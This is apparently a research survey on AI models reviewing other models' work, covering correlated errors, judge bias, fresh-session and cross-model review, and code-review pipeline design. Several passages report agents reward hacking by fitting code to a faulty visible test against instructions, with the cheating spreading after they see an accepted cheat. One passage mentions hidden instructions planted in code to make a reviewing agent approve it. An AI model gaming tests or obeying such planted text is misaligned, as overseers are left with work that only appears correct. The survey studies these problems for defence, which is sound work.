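Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to its own stated probabilities. Two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. Chance agreement is how often the models would agree if each were right on a random set of questions and spread its wrong answers evenly over the other options. For two models that are 80% accurate on four-option questions, chance agreement is about 65%. If their observed agreement is 85%, CAPA is 0.57. A score of 0 means they agree no more than chance predicts, and 1 means they always agree.

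Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in its group. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups on both tests they used.

A positive score does not by itself show that two models have anything in common. CAPA calculates chance agreement as if every question were equally hard, an assumption that Eckhardt and Lee showed to be necessary for independence. Because questions differ in difficulty, even models with nothing in common would usually score above 0. The rise in scores with accuracy is more informative. Goel and colleagues saw only a slight increase in similarity on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain most of that rise.

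The reason for the rise is still unclear. Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging. Strong models may also have stopped making careless, scattered mistakes, so their remaining errors would be mainly on questions with one very tempting wrong option. A few shared "errors" may even be right answers to questions where the answer key is wrong.

Both groups found that this overlap affects models that grade other models. Kim and colleagues had one model judge the others, using its own answers as the key. The judge marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. If such a judge also misses half of the questions that another model misses, and gives the same wrong answer to 60% of those, it approves 30% of the other model's wrong answers.

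Goel and colleagues asked nine judges to mark written answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). They acknowledge that this correlation does not prove that similarity causes the higher marks, but it fits Roytburg and colleagues' finding, in their work on self-preference, that judges do badly on questions they could not answer themselves.

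*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) extends the comparison to forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If the three models' errors are about the same size, averaging their forecasts reduces error variance by only 15%. Averaging the forecasts of three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 would reduce it by 53%.

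Part of that correlation is unavoidable. When something surprising happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, and two perfect forecasters would have identical errors. This also applies to people, but the human figures come from earlier research, which may have used questions that were easier or harder to predict.

### What agreement is worth

Some advocates of N-version programming proposed testing two programs only by comparing their outputs, and assuming that a result was right if both programs gave it. A developer who accepts an answer because two models agree on it makes the same assumption.

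Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they err independently and pick wrong options at random, they agree on about 65% of the questions, and the agreed answer is right 98% of the time. Suppose instead that each model is wrong on 60% of the questions the other gets wrong, and that when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time. They then agree on 79% of the questions, but the agreed answer is right only 91% of the time.

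The agreed answers are still better than those of either model alone. But the developer sees the models agree more often than before, while the share of agreed answers that are wrong has risen from 2% to 9%. Two identical models would agree on everything and be right 80% of the time, which is no better than using one model.

A high rate of agreement can mean that two reviewers are accurate or that they make the same mistakes. To find out which, a developer has to give both reviewers drafts with known errors and count how many of those errors both miss.

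## Does a fresh session or a different model review better?

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether a model reviews its own work better in a new session. (This is Song Tae-Eun, not the Song who co-wrote *Mind the Gap*.) Claude Opus 4.6 wrote, in Korean, ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. One error made a working-day calculator count Saturdays, and another credited OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic had created.

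Claude reviewed every piece in four ways, three times each. A program compared Claude's complaints with the planted errors by location and keywords. The table gives average percentages.

| Where Claude reviewed the work | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, seeing only the work | 27.1 | 31.5 | 28.6 |
| Same session, after writing it | 28.3 | 26.2 | 27.1 |
| Fresh session, seeing the work and the original request | 21.8 | 27.4 | 23.8 |
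| Same session, second pass | 22.7 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

The fresh session's 1.5-point lead over the same session could easily be due to chance. Only the second pass did significantly worse than the fresh session.

The first version of the paper claimed much more. It reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives and that the ranking held in every run, but its statistical tests covered only the first run. In that run, the fresh session scored 37.2% and the same session scored 25.7%. In the second run, the same session scored higher, 28.6% to 25.0%.

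Song later audited the records and found that 92% of the error descriptions in the third same-session run appeared word for word in the script that had created the result files. Unable to confirm that the descriptions were unedited model output, Song excluded the run and withdrew the claim that a fresh session beats a single review in the same session.

The fresh session's advantage would be statistically significant only if the suspect run were included. Excluding that run makes the comparison a little uneven, because the fresh session's average still includes its own weak third run. Over the first two runs, the fresh session averages about 31% and the same session about 27%, but each scored higher in one of the two. The data are too noisy to show whether a fresh session helps. Khullar and colleagues' experiment, in which GPT-5 was better at judging its own code in a new conversation, is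 stronger evidence that it can.

The second pass may also be better than its score indicates. Its prompt asked Claude to focus on parts it had not pointed out before, and Song appears to have scored the two passes separately, so a reviewer that followed the prompt would get no credit in the second pass for errors it had already found. A fairer measure combines both passes, which together found 53 of the 150 errors in the first run, slightly fewer than the 56 found by a single fresh-session review. But 56 was the fresh session's best result, and it found only 37 and 29 in the other two runs.

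Language complicates all these comparisons. Many of the fresh-session reviews were in English, while the same-session reviews were in Korean. The matching program looked for Korean keywords, so it may have missed some correct findings from the fresh sessions.

### Reading the work again

*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) used the same 30 pieces to test whether a second fresh session would find more errors. One fresh-session review found an average of 2.64 of the five planted errors and raised 5.23 false alarms. Adding another fresh session increased the averages to 3.10 errors and 9.70 false alarms. The second session therefore added almost ten false alarms for each extra error found, compared with about two per error in the first review.

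Song also let the reviewer send questions to a new session acting as the author, then review the work again with the answers. With this method, the reviewer found 3.03 errors and raised 8.47 false alarms. In a pilot, some of the new complaints were about the author's answers instead of the work.

Song concludes that the best number of reviews is one, because a reviewer that has already found the obvious errors is under pressure to invent more. That cannot explain why the second fresh session raised so many false alarms, since it had no record of the first. The probable cause is that the same model was repeating the same review.

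The scoring also made the second session look worse, because Song counted the repeat against precision whenever both sessions found the same planted error. F1 fell from 37.6% to 26.3%, but without the duplicates it would have fallen from about 41% to 35%. The second pair of figures is more relevant because a developer can merge duplicates.

These recall figures are about twice as high as those in Song's first paper, where a fresh-session review of the same work found 27% of the errors, compared with 53% here. Song attributes the higher scores to a better matching program. Comparisons within each paper therefore mean more than the absolute figures.

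*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of repeated reviews. A model read 110 faulty pieces of work, produced by another company's model, eight times each. It caught 10.7% of them in one reading and 30.0% across all eight. If every fault had been equally hard to find and the readings had been independent, eight readings would have caught about 60%. The share of correct work that it rejected at least once rose from about 4.5% to 16.0%. Recall rose by roughly 1.65 percentage points for each additional point of false rejection, and this ratio hardly changed between the second reading and the eighth. More than one review can therefore be worthwhile, depending on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm.

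### Adding a different model

A later paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), added 540 reviews by three models from other companies, for a total of 900. Each model reviewed the same 30 pieces with and without the original request. The table gives F1 in per cent and includes Claude's two kinds of fresh-session review for comparison. It leaves out 14 reviews that failed for technical reasons.

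| Reviewer | Without the request | With the request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1 | 32.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0 | 26.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the author | 28.6 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0 | 24.0 |

None of the outside models did significantly better or worse than Claude in a fresh session without the request. GPT-5.4 scored highest, but its lead of less than 4 points could be due to chance.

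Outside models looked better when Song combined reviews. In the first run, one fresh-session review by Claude and one review by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh-session reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). The 14-point difference was statistically significant (confidence interval 7 to 22 points).

GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. By itself, it found 64 errors in that run, as many as two Claude reviews together. A fairer comparison for the mixed pair is two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 pieces with no failed reviews, the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%. That difference was not significant, so the experiment does not show that using two different models works better than using the stronger model twice.

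The mixed pair also found fewer errors than independent reviewers would have. Claude found 37% of the errors in that run and GPT-5.4 found 43%. Together they found 57%, but they would have found about 64% if their misses had been independent. The 57% is probably optimistic, because other combinations of the same reviews found as few as 45%. Adding a third reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the first run's total only from 57% to 58%.

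Song then measured how much the findings overlapped by dividing the number of errors both reviews found by the number at least one found.

| Reviews compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Claude in two fresh sessions | 52% |
| Claude in a fresh session and in the same session | 60% |
| Claude in a fresh session and GPT-5.4 | 46% |
| Claude in a fresh session and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% |

Starting a fresh session seems to have had little effect on which errors Claude found, while changing the model had more. The overlap with Gemini Flash was low partly because Flash found fewer errors, though. Two sessions of the same model can still differ a lot. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of real code reviews, five runs of the same model had only 27 correct findings in common, fewer than the 36 shared by a group of different models.

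Which reviewer does better may also depend on the kind of work. On tutorials, every outside model scored higher than Claude did in any of its four kinds of review. On code, Claude in a fresh session scored highest. Song did not test these differences for significance, and each category had only ten pieces.

Like Tsui's benchmark, this experiment used planted errors, which limits what we can conclude from it. Claude inserted the errors on purpose, so it presumably knew they were wrong. An outside reviewer might help more with mistakes Claude made by accident.

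Song tried a partial check on ReaLMistake, a public collection of real model responses with known errors. Replacing one of two same-model reviews with one by Claude 3 Opus raised recall by only 0.5 points, within the margin of error. The collection uses models from early 2024, and the task is only to judge whether a response contains an error, so this result doesn't settle the question either.

### Hiding the request from the reviewer

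Three of the four models in Song's experiment scored higher when they saw the work without the request behind it. Claude gained 4.8 points, Gemini Flash 3.0 and Gemini Pro 2.2, while GPT-5.4 scored about the same. Song suggests that a reviewer who sees the request mostly checks whether the work meets it, and so pays less attention to contradictions and factual errors.

The evidence for this is weak. Claude's gain fell just short of statistical significance, and Song did not test the other gains for significance. Eight of the 14 failed reviews came from Gemini Flash working without the request. If failed reviews were counted as finding nothing, Flash's gain would fall to 0.9 points.

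The planted errors may also favour a reviewer that can't see the request. Claude added them after writing each piece, so none of them come from misunderstanding what the user wanted. A reviewer that sees only a well-written program for calculating working days can't tell that the user asked for calendar days.

### What happened after each rejection

Song counted errors found but did not have the author revise its work. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, followed the process through to the final answer. The author was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model that solved 52 of 100 olympiad maths problems. Each reviewer accepted or rejected each of the same 100 solutions. After a rejection, the author read the critique and revised its answer once.

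Tanveer compared three reviewers: Flash-Lite itself, OpenAI's medium-sized open model gpt-oss-20b, and Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. Flash-Lite reviewed its solutions without seeing the conversation that had produced them, so even the self-review had context independence. The table shows what happened to every rejected answer.

| Result of the rejection | Flash-Lite (self-review) | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
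|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer repaired | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong answer miscorrected | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong answer unchanged | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Right answer damaged | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Right answer unchanged | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total rejected** | **59** | **28** | **2** |

Flash-Lite rejected 41 of its 48 wrong answers, a recall of 85%, but also 18 of its 52 right ones (35%). gpt-oss-20b had a recall of only 56% and rejected just one right answer (2%). The formula from the first section shows how these rates affected accuracy:

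- Self-review: 0.48 × 0.85 × 0.22 − 0.52 × 0.35 × 0.17 = 0.09 − 0.03 = +0.06
- gpt-oss-20b: 0.48 × 0.56 × 0.44 − 0.52 × 0.02 × 0 = +0.12

Accuracy therefore rose from 52% to 58% with self-review and to 64% with gpt-oss-20b. Although gpt-oss-20b found fewer errors, it produced the larger gain, partly because the author repaired 44% of the wrong answers that gpt-oss-20b rejected but only 22% of those it had rejected itself. Only the gain with gpt-oss-20b was statistically significant. The 6-point difference between the two reviewers was not significant, so the experiment does not establish that the outside reviewer leads to better final answers. The difference in false rejections is much clearer, because self-review rejected 17 right answers that gpt-oss-20b accepted, while gpt-oss-20b rejected none that self-review accepted.

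Self-review damaged only three right answers because the author kept its answer after the other 15 false rejections. Tanveer calls this revision inertia and points out that accuracy would have fallen below 52% if the author had given in every time. The inertia was selective, since Flash-Lite changed 78% of the wrong answers it had rejected but only 17% of the right ones. It may have recognised bad criticism, or it may have reworked the problem and reached the same correct answer.

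A system can also lose good criticism at this stage. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, 2026) compared two ways of organising several models to solve maths problems. In one, a separate reviewer gave advice, but the system could proceed without following it. In the other, the models discussed a shared answer that needed the group's approval. The separate reviewer's warnings were correct 86% of the time, compared with 64% in the group discussion. Yet the system with the separate reviewer solved fewer problems, because its correct warnings were less likely to change the answer.

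Tanveer's experiment has other weaknesses. To stay within a usage limit, it showed reviewers only the last 2,000 characters of each solution. A reviewer may reject a correct answer because it can't see the steps that justify it, and this could affect some models more than others. Also, 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were cut off and unreadable, and Tanveer counted them as acceptances. This lowers the model's measured recall and may also understate how often it rejects correct answers. If the unreadable reviews were spread evenly and would all have been rejections, its false rejection rate would have been about 18%, still half that of self-review.

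The experiment also can't show why gpt-oss-20b was the better reviewer. It came from a different model family, but it may also have been better at solving the problems, and Tanveer does not report how many it could solve alone. Reviewing with gpt-oss-20b also added 85% more tokens than self-review did, so it probably did more work on each problem.

### Different or just stronger?

Larger studies have compared reviewers from the same model family with reviewers from different ones. In a study of 37 models, Lu and colleagues had models review their own answers and one another's, using much the same measure as the generation-verification gap in *Mind the Gap*. Gains were largest when the reviewer and the model that wrote the answer came from different families, smaller when they were different models from the same family, and smallest when models reviewed themselves. The more two models' solutions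 resembled each other, the more often the reviewer accepted wrong answers. Training a model to reason made it less useful for reviewing its own answers but more useful for reviewing those of other families.

Differences in ability could produce much of this pattern. Lu and colleagues averaged each reviewer's results over all the authors in other families. When the reviewer is a strong model, most of those authors are weaker, so they make more mistakes, many of which are probably easier to spot. When it reviews its own work, it has fewer errors to remove, and they are harder to find. To isolate the effect of family, a study would need to compare authors of similar ability.

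In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, Zhang and Shrestha (2026) addressed this problem by comparing each review with what the stronger model in the pair could do alone. They formed 48 pairs from 12 open models, and each model in a pair reviewed the other. The models answered up to 2,500 questions per subject in maths, general knowledge, coding and reasoning. The reviewer read the other model's answer and then wrote the final answer.

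When the stronger model reviewed the weaker one, accuracy rose by an average of 7.6 points over the weaker model alone but was still 3.1 points below the stronger model alone. For example, Qwen3-8B raised Llama-3.1-8B's maths accuracy by 33.2 points, but would have scored another 6.4 points higher alone. When the weaker model reviewed the stronger one, accuracy fell by an average of 1.6 points. Only 9 of the 96 combinations did significantly better than the stronger model alone.

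Zhang and Shrestha call the first effect capability transfer, because the reviewer mostly supplies answers it could have produced alone. Capability transfer could also explain Tanveer's 12-point gain. If gpt-oss-20b can solve more than 64 of the 100 problems alone, a developer would get better results by having it write the answers instead of reviewing them.

The draft misled the reviewers, so they did worse than they could have. On questions that the reviewer had answered correctly alone and the author had not, the final answer was correct 40% of the time when the reviewer was the stronger model and 17% when it was the weaker one. In one case, Llama listed the prime numbers up to 31 but left out 31. Qwen had solved the problem alone, but as the reviewer it copied the incomplete list. A fresh session removes the author's conversation, but any reasoning written into the draft can still mislead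 the reviewer.

Having both models answer separately avoids this. Zhang and Shrestha trained a small program to choose between the two answers, using features such as their length and the probability each model assigned to its own words. This was 1.2 points more accurate than the stronger model alone, and it beat review in both directions at a lower cost. But the program needed training questions with known answers. Taking the answer with the higher average probability was 3.7 points less accurate than the stronger model alone.

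Most of these models worked without extended reasoning and had at most 72 billion parameters. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two much stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 116 programming problems. Each model wrote programs and reviewed both its own and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run the code, and it wrote the final program.

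| Author | Reviewer | Correct before | Fixed | Broken | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 | 6 | 98 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 26 | 5 | 104 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 | 3 | 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 | 13 | 96 |

Claude greatly improved GPT-5.5's programs, but they were still slightly worse than Claude's first drafts. GPT-5.5 made Claude's programs worse. It fixed as many of the failing ones as Claude did when reviewing its own work, but it broke four times as many working ones, apparently because it tended to rewrite code it was unsure about.

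This design can separate the effect of a reviewer's ability from the effect of using a different model from the author. Self-review and cross-model review each used both models once as author and once as reviewer, so differences in ability should roughly cancel out. The two self-reviews together produced 204 correct programs and the two cross-model reviews produced 200, so there is no sign here that using a different model helped. Which model reviewed did seem to matter, since Claude's reviews led to 210 correct programs and GPT-5.5's to 194. This is only one pair of models, and Claude's few errors left little room for improvement, but few other experiments separate the two effects.

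*X-Coder* (2026) found a result that seems to favour using different models. It used majority votes to decide the correct outputs for 500 programming tasks. A vote among four solutions from one DeepSeek model was right 89.9% of the time, while a vote among two from DeepSeek and two from a Qwen model was right 92.6% of the time. But there was no vote among four Qwen solutions, so the improvement may just have come from Qwen being more accurate. Song's comparison with two Claude reviews has the same problem.

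Two models that solve problems equally well can differ in how well they review. In one example from *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini each answered 803 of 1,000 general-knowledge questions correctly. Both then reviewed answers by Claude Haiku 5.5, which had got 786 right. GPT-5.4-mini corrected 93 wrong answers and made 66 correct ones wrong, raising the total to 813. Haiku 4.5 corrected 98 but made 122 wrong, lowering the total to 762.

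The reviewer from the other company did better mostly because Claude Haiku 4.5 overturned almost twice as many right answers, not because Haiku was too lenient toward another Claude model. As in Tanveer's experiment, the reviewers differed mainly in how much correct work they rejected or changed.

### When the reviewer is too weak

Tanveer's weakest reviewer, Llama-3.1-8B, accepted 98 of the 100 solutions and changed none of the final answers, but doubled the number of tokens used. Tanveer describes this as a capability floor, below which a reviewer uses more tokens without changing the results.

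A weak reviewer can do more harm when it rejects correct work. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), the same Llama model rejected between 398 and 490 correct programs from a set of basic Python problems, depending on the prompt. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to explain its verdicts, it accepted no faulty programs, down from 19, but rejected 451 correct ones, up from 184. Tanveer used one review prompt, and Llama had mostly returned empty text under an earlier, longer version, so Llama's near-total acceptance may not extend to other tasks or instructions.

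The damage also depends on who writes the final answer. In Tanveer's study, the model under review could ignore a bad critique. In Zhang and Shrestha's study, the reviewer wrote the final answer, and accuracy fell significantly in 22 of the 48 cases where a weaker model reviewed a stronger one. In the worst case, Llama-3.2-3B reviewed Qwen3-8B's code and lowered accuracy by 12 points.

A small reviewer sometimes does almost as well as a large one. *Variation in Verification* finds that the gap between GPT-4o and a 7-billion-parameter reviewer narrows when problems are very easy or very hard, and when the model being reviewed is strong. But neither reviewer helps much in these conditions, so using the small one may save money on a review of little value.

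## How should an AI review pipeline be built?

Most of these experiments tested one part of a review at a time, so anyone who builds a full pipeline has to combine the results and guess where results are missing. The table gives one possible design for checking code that an AI agent wrote. The last column shows whether each choice rests on experiments with AI, on studies of people, or on conjecture.

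| Step | Who does it | What they don't see | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests from the specification | A separate session | The author's code | Conjecture |
| Write the code | The author | Some of the tests | Conjecture |
| Review the code | A new session of the author's model | The author's conversation | Tested on AI, with mixed results |
| Review it again with a specific task | A model from another family | The first reviewer's findings | Different family: tested on AI, with mixed results. Specific task: carried over from human studies. Hidden findings: conjecture |
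| Check each complaint | A session that can run the code | Who made the complaint | Checking: carried over from human studies. Hidden source: conjecture |
| Repair the code | The author | Complaints that failed the check | Repair: tested on AI. Hidden complaints: conjecture |
| Follow up | Someone other than the author | The author's account of the repair | Separate follow-up: carried over from human studies. Hidden account: conjecture |
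| Decide risky or disputed cases | A person | The reviewers' verdicts, at first | Conjecture |

### Separating the tests from the code

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to write code that lets customers return goods within 30 days of delivery, and the agent mistakenly counts from the order date. If the same agent writes the tests, it will probably count from the order date again, and the faulty code will pass. A separate session that writes the tests from the specification, without seeing the code, can't copy this mistake, although it might misread the specification in the same way.

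The author needs to see some of the tests because their results help it correct its work, but it may write code that passes them without solving the problem. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular test cases and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Most of the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% still cheated. In a later experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated when the instructions added that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

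Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, but did not try this. In the shop example, a hidden test might use an order that took ten days to arrive.

### Two separate reviews

A new session then reviews the code, using the specification and the test results but not the conversation in which the author decided to count from the order date. *CoWriter* (2026), a system for writing documents with a language model, similarly gives its reviewer the draft and the writing goal but not the chat history. Fresh sessions clearly helped in Khullar and colleagues' experiment but had no clear benefit in Song's. Song's reviewers also did slightly better without the original request, but the reviewer here needs the specification because nothing in the code shows that the shop wanted to count from delivery.

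The second reviewer comes from another model family. A developer should choose it mainly for how well it reviews, since using a different family has brought no clear benefit by itself. The reviewer also gets a specific task, such as listing every date the program uses and finding the sentence in the specification that justifies each one. Tasks like this helped human inspectors more than general checklists did.

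The second reviewer doesn't see what the first one found, because that could influence its own reading. The closest evidence on AI comes from Vaid's experiments with teams, in which agents could read a record of their teammates' code submissions, labeled to show which ones the system had accepted. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated too, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. Other OpenAI models and two small open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 did not, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

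Rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading. Vaid added an AI reviewer that rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that later saw the cheat in the record also cheated. One likely reason is that agents could learn from the record how to pass the faulty test, even when the cheat was marked as rejected.

Switching to a new agent removed most of the effect of seeing an accepted cheat. When agents that had seen one moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% if it had started with an empty record.

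These agents were writing code, so we can only guess that reviewers would behave the same way. But a reviewer that sees another one approve a cheat may well treat the cheat as acceptable, and keeping reviewers' records separate takes little effort. A developer could also remove rejected code from any record that authors can read, a measure Vaid suggests testing.

### Checking the complaints

Two reviewers will probably raise more false alarms than one, as they did when Song combined reviews. Another session therefore takes each complaint separately and tries to confirm it by running the code. For the returns policy, it could invent an order that a customer placed on 1 March, received on 11 March and tried to return on 5 April. That is 25 days after delivery and 35 days after the order, so the faulty code refuses the return. This confirms the complaint, and the author gets a failing test along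 with the criticism.

Human inspection meetings were good at removing false alarms, and Shao and colleagues used a second model for a similar purpose when they trained their proof verifier. The checker doesn't need to know who made a complaint or whether both reviewers made it, because two reviewers can share a mistake. Some valid complaints, such as that the code is hard to follow, have no failing test, so the checker should pass them on as unconfirmed instead of dropping them.

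### Getting the author to act

Correct criticism helps only if the author acts on it. In Yang's experiment on olympiad maths problems, correct criticism from a separate reviewer changed the next answer 33.6% of the time and led to a repair 5.1% of the time. When the models discussed a shared answer that all of them had to approve, correct criticism changed the answer 93.5% of the time and led to a repair 28.6% of the time.

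The author that ignored good advice also held on to more of its right answers. When the separate reviewer objected to a right answer, the system kept that answer 92% of the time, compared with 71% in the discussion. This is a reason to check complaints before the author sees them. If most of the complaints that pass the check are valid, an author that accepts most complaints will spoil fewer right answers.

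It is less clear how to raise uptake. When Yang required the author to acknowledge each criticism, uptake fell to 17.5% and the share of problems solved fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. Apparently the author could acknowledge a criticism and then leave its answer unchanged. Putting the criticism directly into the author's working context raised the share solved to 86.3%, but uptake was 22.7%, still lower than in the original system. Requiring the author to make the new failing test pass seems more promising, but this is still conjecture.

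*ActuBench* (Schmidt, 2026) gives an example of a repair step in regular use. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote exam questions for actuaries, and OpenAI's o3 checked them. If o3 found a fault, Claude had one chance to fix it before o3 checked again. o3 flagged about 60% of the questions, and about three-quarters of those passed after the repair. The rest, 15% of all questions, stayed in the collection with a warning. Schmidt does not report how many of o3's objections were correct, so some repairs may have changed questions that were already sound.

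### Following up

A new session checks the repairs, as the moderator does in a Fagan inspection. It compares the old and new code with the list of confirmed complaints, then runs all the tests, including the hidden ones. It doesn't see the author's account of the repair, which could persuade it that the repair worked.

One round of inspection may not be enough. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (Calboreanu, 2026), Claude agents inspected 7,152 lines of instructions for a system of seven Claude agents, with repairs between rounds. Over nine rounds, they found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 defects, 51 in total.

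The numbers rose and fell partly because the inspectors saw more in later rounds. At first, each one read a single file. They found all five mismatches between the agents' data formats in round 4 or later, once they were comparing files. In one case, an agent stored a value as "priority_score" and the next agent looked for "fix_priority", which could have made a step fail without warning. A single round with every file loaded might have found most of the 51 defects, but Calboreanu did not try this. A reviewer of a code change should likewise see the code that depends on it. For the returns policy, that might include the program that emails customers their return deadline.

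The author and the inspector came from the same model family, so the clean ninth round shows only that Claude had stopped finding defects. To test for shared blind spots, Calboreanu planted five defects in a 114-line specification and had a model from each of four companies inspect it three times. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found all five every time, Claude Opus 4.8 found an average of 4.7, and Grok 4.3 found four.

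Calboreanu counts this as direct evidence against shared blind spots, but five planted defects in a short document show very little about what Claude missed in the real system. The only one of the five that Claude ever missed was a mismatch between files, and the other three companies' models found it every time. If anything, that hints at a weakness in having Claude inspect alone. Calboreanu also recommends continuing to inspect until two rounds in a row find nothing, which is a stricter rule than the study followed.

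### Checking before an error spreads

Where the checks are placed matters when each agent builds on the previous one's work. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested this with a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. The first extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote the text and the fourth reviewed it. Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures right after the first step. Without checks, 60.7% of these errors survived in the final report. With one check at the end, 58.4% survived, and with a check at every handoff, 16.2% did.

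The final check could detect errors but not trigger corrections, so the result doesn't show that a final check followed by a repair would fail. The checks also compared each figure with a known correct value, which a real pipeline would have to look up.

Almost all of the benefit came from the check after the first agent, which caught 75.4% of the errors. The three checks together caught 76.9%. Singh and Pawar multiply the miss rates of the three checks and predict that about 10.6% of errors will survive. But 23.1% survived, because the later checks mostly caught errors that the first check had already caught. This is the same mistake as multiplying the miss rates of two reviewers who find the same defects hard.

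The paper also concludes that errors are almost impossible to catch once they are part of the text, because the last check missed 89.3% of them. However, earlier checks had already removed many errors, and only about a quarter were still there for the last check. A test with GPT-4o gives better evidence for checking early. The model looked for the same errors without knowing the correct values, and found 72.0% straight after the first step and 50.9% in the final report, although some of the errors had probably dropped out of the text by then.

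Catching an error did not always lead to a correction. In 87 of 266 cases (32.7%), the next agent removed the wrong figure without adding the right one, which left a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar suggest giving the agent the correct value.

For a code change, the earliest useful check is on the specification and its tests, before anyone writes the code. The person who asked for the new returns policy could read a few test cases in a minute and confirm that the 30 days start at delivery. This recommendation is conjecture, but the check takes little effort, and a mistake in the specification or tests would mislead both the author and the reviewers.

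### Does a person still need to review the code?

Monperrus argues in *The End of Code Review* (2026) that companies should stop requiring people to review every change. He lists four purposes of code review: finding defects, enforcing style, sharing knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. He argues that agents can serve all four faster and more cheaply than people. He also argues that having people approve code written by agents gives false assurance, because a reviewer who sees plausible code and passing tests has no time to look deeper and approves it. As agents write more code, the review queue grows and people read each change more superficially.

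The figures on workload support him. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change at Meta grew by 106% in a year and that each developer made 51% more changes, which is roughly three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that the median change across many companies grew by 64%, and that developers would ideally spend only about 7% of their time on reviews. At the PSP's limit of 200 lines an hour, a 1,000-line change takes five hours to read.

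Review was often superficial even before AI. The post *party of one for code review*, in the programmer Kent Beck's newsletter, calls Fagan's inspections too tedious and the casual reviews that replaced them too shallow.

Monperrus has weaker support for the claim that agents find defects as well as people do. Much of his evidence shows that agents can fix reported software problems, which demonstrates an ability to write code. *The End of Code Review?* (2026), an article about review workflows, cites the c-CRAB benchmark, on which several review agents together handled only about 40% of real review tasks. Monperrus also describes agents' reviews as deterministic, but on *SWR-Bench*, repeated reviews by the same model often found different defects.

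He suggests requiring several agents, possibly based on different models, to agree before they approve a change, so that one can catch what another misses. This helps less than it seems to if the models make the same errors. He also acknowledges that an attacker could hide instructions in the code to make a reviewing agent approve it, and that nobody has a complete defence against this.

Allspaw (2026), in *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection*, accuses Monperrus of relying on a "substitution myth". In this pattern, someone divides a person's work into separate functions, shows that a machine can perform each one, and concludes that the person is unnecessary. Allspaw thinks the list of functions leaves out much of what a good reviewer contributes. If a piece of code confuses an experienced engineer, it may be too complicated. A colleague may also ask whether the change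 is necessary, notice that something is missing, or remember an incident from last week. People also read more carefully when they are responsible for the result.

Some of these advantages depend on information, so a company could reduce them by giving its agents incident reports and plans. In the shop example, perhaps only someone who works there knows that the warehouse records deliveries a day late. The point about confusion is harder to answer while people have to maintain the code. Neither Monperrus nor Allspaw ran an experiment comparing human and AI reviewers, so their exchange doesn't show how many defects a company would miss without human review.

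Other replies accept that people will read less code but propose a different job for them. *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, by a developer who runs a pipeline like the one Monperrus recommends, argues that people's work moves from inspecting code to deciding what it should do. Laycock (2026), in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, suggests that companies have been using code review to solve the wrong problems.

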